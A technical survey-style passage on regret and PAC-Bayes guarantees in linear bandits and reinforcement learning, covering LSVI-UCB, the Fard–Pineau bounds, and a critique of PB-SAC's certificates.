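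Earlier analyses used a fixed term for the prior, such as the $\sqrt\alpha\,B$ in the confidence ellipsoid. Here the term is $\Pi_t$, which shrinks as the data outweigh the prior. For a learner that forgets, however, $\Pi_t$ need not tend to zero and can increase, contrary to Werge and colleagues' description. With one feature, $\gamma=0.99$, $\sigma^2=0.15$, $B=1$ and a standard normal prior, $\Pi_t$ falls from 1 to 0.05 after 100 rounds of data. If the next 500 rounds provide no information about this feature, it climbs back to 0.51. Even with constant data, it levels off at about 0.04. Their regret proof still holds because it requires only $\Pi_t\le\Pi_0$.

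Let $P_T$ be the total distance the parameter moves. Unless this drift is very small, Thompson sampling with $K$ actions and a suitably widened posterior has regret of order $d^{3/4}(\log K)^{3/8}P_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, up to other logarithmic factors. The regret of the optimistic version lacks the factor $(\log K)^{3/8}$. A more complicated algorithm with restarts attains the lower bound for the problem, $d^{2/3}P_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

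Werge and colleagues ran simulations with 48 actions per round and a parameter that jumped every 1,000 rounds. The table shows the average regret after 4,000 rounds over 100 runs. Randomised optimism draws one random confidence width per round and uses it for all actions.

| Algorithm | 2 features | 16 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, earlier weighted estimate | 456 | 1,278 | 1,290 |
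| Optimism, weighted posterior | 470 | 1,478 | 1,428 |
| Thompson sampling, earlier weighted estimate | 376 | 1,077 | 1,139 |
| Thompson sampling, weighted posterior | 329 | 720 | 846 |
| Randomised optimism, earlier weighted estimate | 294 | 476 | 504 |
| Randomised optimism, weighted posterior | 268 | 434 | 474 |

The weighted posterior improved both randomised methods but not the deterministic one. Some of the gain for Thompson sampling may come from less exploration, because its random perturbations, with the settings used, were roughly half as large as the earlier method's. All the randomised learners ran without the widening that their regret bounds require, and every learner used the true amount of drift to set $\gamma$. Moving the prior mean to a distance of 10 from the origin, when the true parameter had length 1, raised the regret noticeably, and a distance of 100 could severely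 degrade performance, especially for the randomised methods.

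## Reinforcement learning, where actions change the state

A bandit learner's action determines what it observes but doesn't affect the rewards available later. In reinforcement learning, the action also changes the situation the learner faces next. For example, a doctor treating one patient over several weeks has to consider how today's dose will affect the patient's condition next week.

### States, transitions and value functions

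The usual model is the Markov decision process, here with episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$ the learner observes a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state from a transition distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$, which depends on the past only through the current state and action.

The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode under policy $\pi$. We write $(P_hV)(s,a)$ for the expected value of $V$ at the next state. The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation

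$$Q_h^*(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+(P_hV_{h+1}^*)(s,a),\qquad V_h^*(s)=\max_aQ_h^*(s,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}^*=0$. Suppose one dose earns 0.9 now and leads to a state worth 2, while another earns 0.2 and leads to a state worth 3. The second is better, at 3.2 against 2.9, although a bandit learner would prefer the first. Regret after $K$ episodes is the sum of $V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1)$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and $s_1$ that episode's first state.

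### Regression on an estimated target

A learner that knew the transitions could solve the Bellman equation backwards from the last step. Without them, it can use regression. At step $h$ it already has an estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$, and it predicts $r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ from features of the state and action. In episode $i$ the noise in this target is

$$\xi_i=\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^i)-(P_h\hat V_{h+1})(s_h^i,a_h^i).$$

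If the function were fixed in advance, $\xi_i$ would have mean zero given the history, and the sums would form a martingale. But the learner computes $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the same episodes, so the function depends on the states at which the regression evaluates it.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability, and no room contains a reward. To encourage exploration, the learner assigns a value of 1 to unvisited rooms and 0 to visited ones. After 50 episodes, 60.5% of the rooms are still unvisited on average, so the action is worth about 0.605 under these values. But the learner's data contain only visited rooms, so the regression target is 0 in all 50 episodes and the learner estimates the action's value as 0, as if no rooms were left to explore. If the values had been fixed beforehand, an average over 50 episodes would have a standard error of only about 0.07.

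### Predictable targets

The most direct remedy is to compute the target from other data. The learner can collect one batch of episodes to estimate the values at the last step, a second batch for the step before, and so on. Each batch's target is then fixed before the batch begins, so the errors $\xi_i$ are martingale differences and the self-normalised bound from linear bandits applies with $\sigma=H/2$. In the example, a valuation based on the first 25 episodes gives an unbiased target for the next 25. But each regression uses only $1/H$ of the episodes, so its error is about $\sqrt H$ times as large.

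Alternatively, the learner can compute the target for each episode from the value function it had before that episode, and never revise the target. This also preserves the martingale, but the regression then mixes recent targets with early ones that may be very inaccurate.

The optimal value function $V^*$ is also a valid target because, although unknown, it does not depend on the data. Splitting $\hat V$ into $V^*$ and the correction $\hat V-V^*$ therefore leaves only the correction needing further treatment.

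### Covering all possible value functions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use all the data at every step. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which

$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$$

for known feature vectors $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ entries and unknown $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h$. The expectation $(P_hV)(s,a)$ is then linear in the features for every function $V$. Whatever target the learner uses, the linear regression is correctly specified, and it can predict values for state-action pairs the learner has never seen.

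Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, adds an exploration bonus to the least-squares estimate $\hat w_h$:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\Bigl\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat w_h+\beta\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\,H\Bigr\},\qquad\hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a).$$

Here $\Lambda_h$ is the matrix of past feature vectors, written $V_t$ in linear bandits. Every value function the algorithm can produce has this form, so a vector, a matrix and the number $\beta$ describe it completely. The proof has three steps.

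1. Choose a finite set of $N$ functions such that every possible $\hat V_{h+1}$ lies very close to one of them. The matrix has about $d^2/2$ free entries, so $\log N$ is of order $d^2$, up to logarithms.
2. Apply the self-normalised bound to each of the $N$ functions with error probability $\delta/N$. This is valid because the analyst can fix the functions before seeing the data.
3. Replace the actual $\hat V_{h+1}$ by its nearest neighbour in the set, and add the small difference to the error bound.

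With a fixed target, the regression error would be at most of order $\sqrt d\,H\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$. Covering the possible targets raises the factor $\sqrt d\,H$ to $dH$ because the cover must account for the matrix in the exploration bonus. For functions described by $\hat w_h$ alone, $\log N$ would be of order $d$, no larger than the log-determinant already in the bound.

With $\beta$ of order $dH$, backward induction from the last step shows that $\hat Q_h$ is never below $Q_h^*$, so the learner is optimistic. The regret is then at most a multiple of the sum of the bonuses along the visited path, plus a martingale. Over $T=KH$ total steps, the determinant argument gives regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ up to logarithms, regardless of the number of states.

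For ten features and ten steps per episode, this regret bound falls below the largest possible loss after a million steps if we ignore constants and logarithms. If we include the logarithms and take a constant of 1 and an error probability of 0.05, it takes about 700 million steps. The bonus contains $\log T$, so the learner must know the total number of steps beforehand. If the transitions and rewards are only linear up to an error $\zeta$, the regret bound grows by about $\zeta dHT$. In the same example, an error of 1% makes this term as large as the largest possible loss.

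Later work removed the contribution of covering from the leading term. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu and co-authors, 2022) obtains regret of order $dH\sqrt T$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The first version was wrong because of how it constructed an optimistic value function. The corrected version uses a "rare-switching" value function from He and co-authors. The learner updates this function only occasionally, which keeps the family of possible functions small.

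### Guarantees for every accuracy

Dividing the regret by $K$ shows how many episodes the learner needs to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. LSVI-UCB needs on the order of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues give $H^3$ instead of $H^4$, which is too small by a factor of $H$. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the correct exponent. It also lists as open the gap between $H^4$ and the $H^3$ achieved for problems with finitely many states, although the improved regret bound of 2022 had already closed it.

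The survey covers a counterpart of time-uniform bounds that Christoph Dann, Tor Lattimore and Emma Brunskill introduced, called uniform-PAC. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\varepsilon$ at once, at most $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ episodes have a loss above $\varepsilon$. Since the total loss equals the integral over $\varepsilon$ of the number of episodes that lose more than $\varepsilon$,

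$$\mathrm{Reg}_K\le\int_0^H\min\{K,N(\varepsilon,\delta)\}\,d\varepsilon$$

for all $K$ simultaneously. If $N(\varepsilon,\delta)=C/\varepsilon^2$, the integral is at most $2\sqrt{CK}$. An ordinary PAC guarantee, which fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance, does not limit how often the learner loses slightly less than $\varepsilon$.

### Averaging over value functions

The change-of-measure formula offers an alternative to the finite cover. For step $h$, let $\phi_i$ be the feature vector in episode $i$, and for any fixed function $V$ with values between 0 and $H$ define

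$$S_t(V)=\sum_{i=1}^t\phi_i\bigl(V(s_{h+1}^i)-(P_hV)(s_h^i,a_h^i)\bigr).$$

The mixture behind the confidence ellipsoid gives a supermartingale for each $V$. We put a prior $\nu$ on value functions and insert the logarithm of this supermartingale into the master theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after every episode and for all distributions $\rho$ over value functions,

$$\mathbb E_{V\sim\rho}\Bigl[\|S_t(V)\|^2_{\Lambda_t^{-1}}\Bigr]\le\frac{H^2}{4}\Bigl(2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+2\log\frac1\delta+\log\det\Lambda_t\Bigr),$$

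where $\Lambda_t=I+\sum_{i\le t}\phi_i\phi_i^\top$. Because $S_t(V)$ is linear in $V$, Jensen's inequality extends the bound to the average value function under $\rho$, so the learner may use that average as its target.

The example with 100 rooms has one feature, which always equals 1, and values lie between 0 and 1. After 50 episodes, the left-hand side is about 18. With $\delta=0.05$ and no KL term, the right-hand side would be 2.5, so the bound would fail. A uniform prior over all $2^{100}$ ways of marking rooms as visited or unvisited adds a KL divergence of 69, which raises the right-hand side to 37.

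For the functions in LSVI-UCB, a posterior concentrated near the estimate has a KL divergence of order $d^2$ from a uniform prior, so in the worst case averaging over the posterior is no better than covering the function class. Averaging helps if the prior already favours functions close to the estimate, perhaps because the learner has solved a similar task.

### The first batch bounds

The first PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning had this use in mind. In *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Fard and Pineau consider finitely many states and a fixed batch of independently sampled transitions. Future rewards count less by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step. For a value function $Q$, let $\hat BQ(s,a)$ be the sample average of $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Since each hypothesis $Q$ supplies its own target, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one separately,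 and PAC-Bayes covers the choice among them. With at least $n$ samples for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs, for all $\rho$,

$$\mathbb E_\rho\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb E_\rho\|Q-\hat BQ\|_\infty+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log(SAn/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest error over all pairs and $c$ is the range of the targets' expected values. A second theorem puts the prior on transition models instead.

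They tested the bound in a grid world with puddles to avoid, using the value function of one map as the prior for another. The learner chose how much weight to give the prior by minimising the bound. In *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012) ran a similar test on the mountain car problem, in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. The puddle rows show regret and the car rows show the squared error of the estimated values, each averaged over 100 runs.

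| New task | Data only | Bayesian posterior | PAC-Bayes choice | Weight on prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddles, similar map | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Puddles, different map | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Car, similar dynamics | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Car, different reward | 0.03 | 2.38 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The bound worked well for deciding when to trust the prior, but it gave no useful guarantee. The puddle world has 45 states and four actions, and the learner had 20 samples per state-action pair. With $\gamma=0.9$, $c=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a KL divergence of zero, the penalty alone is 5.4. Fard and Pineau used an optimistic value of $c$ to make the selection work.

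The later bound allows continuous states and dependent observations, but it concerns one fixed policy. It limits the squared error by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the observed squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, plus a penalty, minus the variance of the target. The multiplier is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$. The variance of the target is zero in the deterministic mountain car problem. Elsewhere, the learner must know or estimate it, for instance by drawing two next states from the same state.

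### Martingales and chains that forget

Fard and colleagues handle dependent observations by assuming that the process mixes, meaning that the distribution of later states gradually stops depending on the starting state. Martingale arguments do not need this assumption. They require a target that is fixed or predictable and next states that follow the transition distribution given the past, but the learner can choose its actions in any way. Standard mixing arguments require the states to form a Markov chain, which generally excludes a learner that changes its policy in response to its whole history. They also require a known upper bound on how long the chain takes to mix.

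A mixing assumption supports conclusions about states the learner has hardly visited. Suppose a machine has two modes, one earning 1 per step and the other earning 0, and switches between them with probability 0.001 per step. Its long-run average is 1/2, but in 37% of runs of 1,000 steps it never leaves its starting mode. In those runs, a martingale bound correctly shows that switches are rare but doesn't determine the long-run average. A mixing bound covers the long-run average because it uses a forgetting time supplied by the analyst, which implies that 1,000 steps amount to very few independent observations. If the analyst instead estimated the forgetting time from a run without a switch, the machine would appear to forget immediately because the reward would be constant.

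The relevant sequence must also be Markov. Bahareh Tasdighi and co-authors treated Bellman errors as a Markov chain when analyzing PBAC, a PAC-Bayes exploration method. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. State A leads to C, which earns $+1$ at every step, and B leads to D, which earns $-1$. Leaving A or B earns nothing. With $\gamma=0$ and all values estimated as zero, the Bellman error is 0 in both A and B, but the next error is $+1$ after A and $-1$ after B.

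Zitouni and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning problems do not naturally yield martingales, but Jin and colleagues' proof shows that these problems do once the target is fixed.

### PB-SAC

PB-SAC, which Zitouni and colleagues first presented in October 2025, uses a PAC-Bayes bound while training a neural network policy. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values. PB-SAC places a normal distribution over the policy network's weights, centred on the current policy. To explore, it draws several policies from this distribution and follows the one whose action has the highest estimated value.

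Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm collects 100 fresh trajectories of up to 500 steps. It uses some of them to adjust the distribution over policies to raise a lower bound on its expected return, and computes the bound from the rest. It then holds the policy fixed while the value network adapts to 256 policies drawn from the new distribution. Without this pause, performance dropped after every update.

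The bound reads as follows. Let $m$ be the number of trajectories, $H$ their length, $R$ the largest reward and $V(\theta)$ the expected discounted return of policy $\theta$, with $\hat V(\theta)$ its importance-weighted estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors $\rho$,

$$\mathbb E_\rho[V(\theta)]\ge\mathbb E_\rho[\hat V(\theta)]-\sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{m(1-\gamma^2)}\,\tau\Bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\nu)+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Bigr)}.$$

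The number $\tau$ measures how slowly the influence of the chain's past states fades. The proof uses Daniel Paulin's extension of McDiarmid's inequality to Markov chains, which limits the fluctuations of a function that changes little when one observation changes. A reward at step $h$ affects the average return by at most $\gamma^{h-1}R/m$, and the squares of these maximum effects sum to the fraction in the bound.

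The table gives the penalty for $m=100$, $H=500$, $R=1$ and the paper's settings $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$. The largest possible return is 99.3. The last row treats each trajectory as a single observation, which requires no assumption about forgetting because the trajectories are independent.

| Method | KL = 0 | KL = 10 | KL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=4$ | 2.3 | 5.0 | 14.4 |
| $\tau=100$ | 11.5 | 25.2 | 71.8 |
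| $\tau=1{,}000$ | 36.5 | 79.7 | 227 |
| One observation per trajectory | 16.2 | 35.3 | 100.6 |

The mixing argument therefore helps only if $\tau$ is below about 196. Reserving half of the trajectories for the bound makes every entry 1.41 times as large.

Zitouni and colleagues trained PB-SAC for a million steps on each of four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Its returns were similar to SAC's and higher than PBAC's. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, which suits PBAC better, PB-SAC outperformed both. The reported lower bounds rose as the policies improved, and on HalfCheetah they became informative within 100,000 steps.

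PB-SAC gets more data than SAC in this comparison. Its 50 updates each use 100 trajectories of 500 steps, for a total of 2.5 million steps, so these must be in addition to the million training steps. PB-SAC uses the extra data to adjust its policy distribution, which SAC cannot do.

### Repeated certificates and a moving prior

PB-SAC computes the bound about 50 times per run, each time with an error probability of 10%. The chance that at least one of these bounds fails can be much larger than 10%, as with repeated checking of medical data. If the failures were independent and each had probability 10%, all 50 bounds would hold in only 0.5% of runs. A user who stops training as soon as the bound looks good enough, or reports the best one, therefore has no 90% guarantee.

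This can be repaired with a modest increase in the penalty. Giving each of 50 updates an error probability of $\delta/50$ raises the penalty by 14% at a KL divergence of 10. If the number of updates is unknown, giving update $k$ an error probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$ raises it by 27% at the fiftieth update. Even then, each certificate applies only to the distribution at the moment of the update, and SAC keeps changing the policy for another 20,000 steps before the next update.

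The changing prior does not cause this difficulty, because PB-SAC moves the prior towards the posterior only after computing the bound, then collects new trajectories before computing the next one. Each prior therefore depends only on data collected before the trajectories used in its bound, as in the restart argument for learned priors. This would no longer hold if later bounds reused the earlier trajectories.

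The KL term in PB-SAC's bound is unnecessary, because PB-SAC chooses the posterior on one part of the trajectories and computes the bound on the other, so the posterior is already fixed when the second part enters the bound. A simpler certificate would draw a new policy from the final posterior for each of 100 new episodes and apply Hoeffding's inequality to their returns. This certificate needs no prior, importance weights or mixing time, and its penalty is 10.7 for the settings in the table.

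Two other problems affect even a single certificate. The importance weight of a trajectory is a product over all its steps, so changing one action can change the weight of the entire return. With a reward of 1 at every step, changing the last of 500 actions could reduce the weighted return from about 99 to 0, but the proof allows for a change of only 0.007. Zitouni and colleagues assume that the weighted rewards stay bounded, which does not prevent this jump. The implementation also rescales the weights relative to one another, so they can exceed the true weights. This invalidates the argument that limiting large weights only makes the bound more cautious.

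The second problem is that the theorem defines $\tau$ through the worst pair of starting states, while PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly correlations decay along the trajectories it observed. The definition also makes $\tau$ at least 4. PB-SAC uses the largest estimate so far, which makes an underestimate less likely but does not rule it out. In a test on HalfCheetah, Zitouni and colleagues fixed $\tau$ at values from 1 to 1,000, and the certificates became looser as it grew but remained informative. The certificates are therefore useful indicators during training, but the theorem does not establish their stated 90% confidence.

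### PAC-Bayes and its alternatives

According to Steier, PAC-Bayes is most useful when nobody can verify the assumptions behind bounds like Jin and colleagues', which require the features to describe the environment correctly. A PAC-Bayes bound on the return can certify a distribution over neural network policies even if none of them is close to optimal, but when the stronger assumptions hold, it is usually looser than the bounds that rely on them. The survey identifies dependence over time as the main technical gap, since most existing results assume independent trajectories or account for the dependence with loose variance terms. It describes Fard and colleagues' bound as applying to policies and independent trajectories, but their theorem concerns value functions and allows dependent data.

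*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a PAC-Bayes bound for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models using a reward model learned from people's preferences. The bound applies to the trained policy on a fixed number of evaluation prompts, and its prior must be independent of those prompts and the model's responses to them. It therefore does not by itself cover repeated evaluation during training or a prior learned from the same evaluation data.
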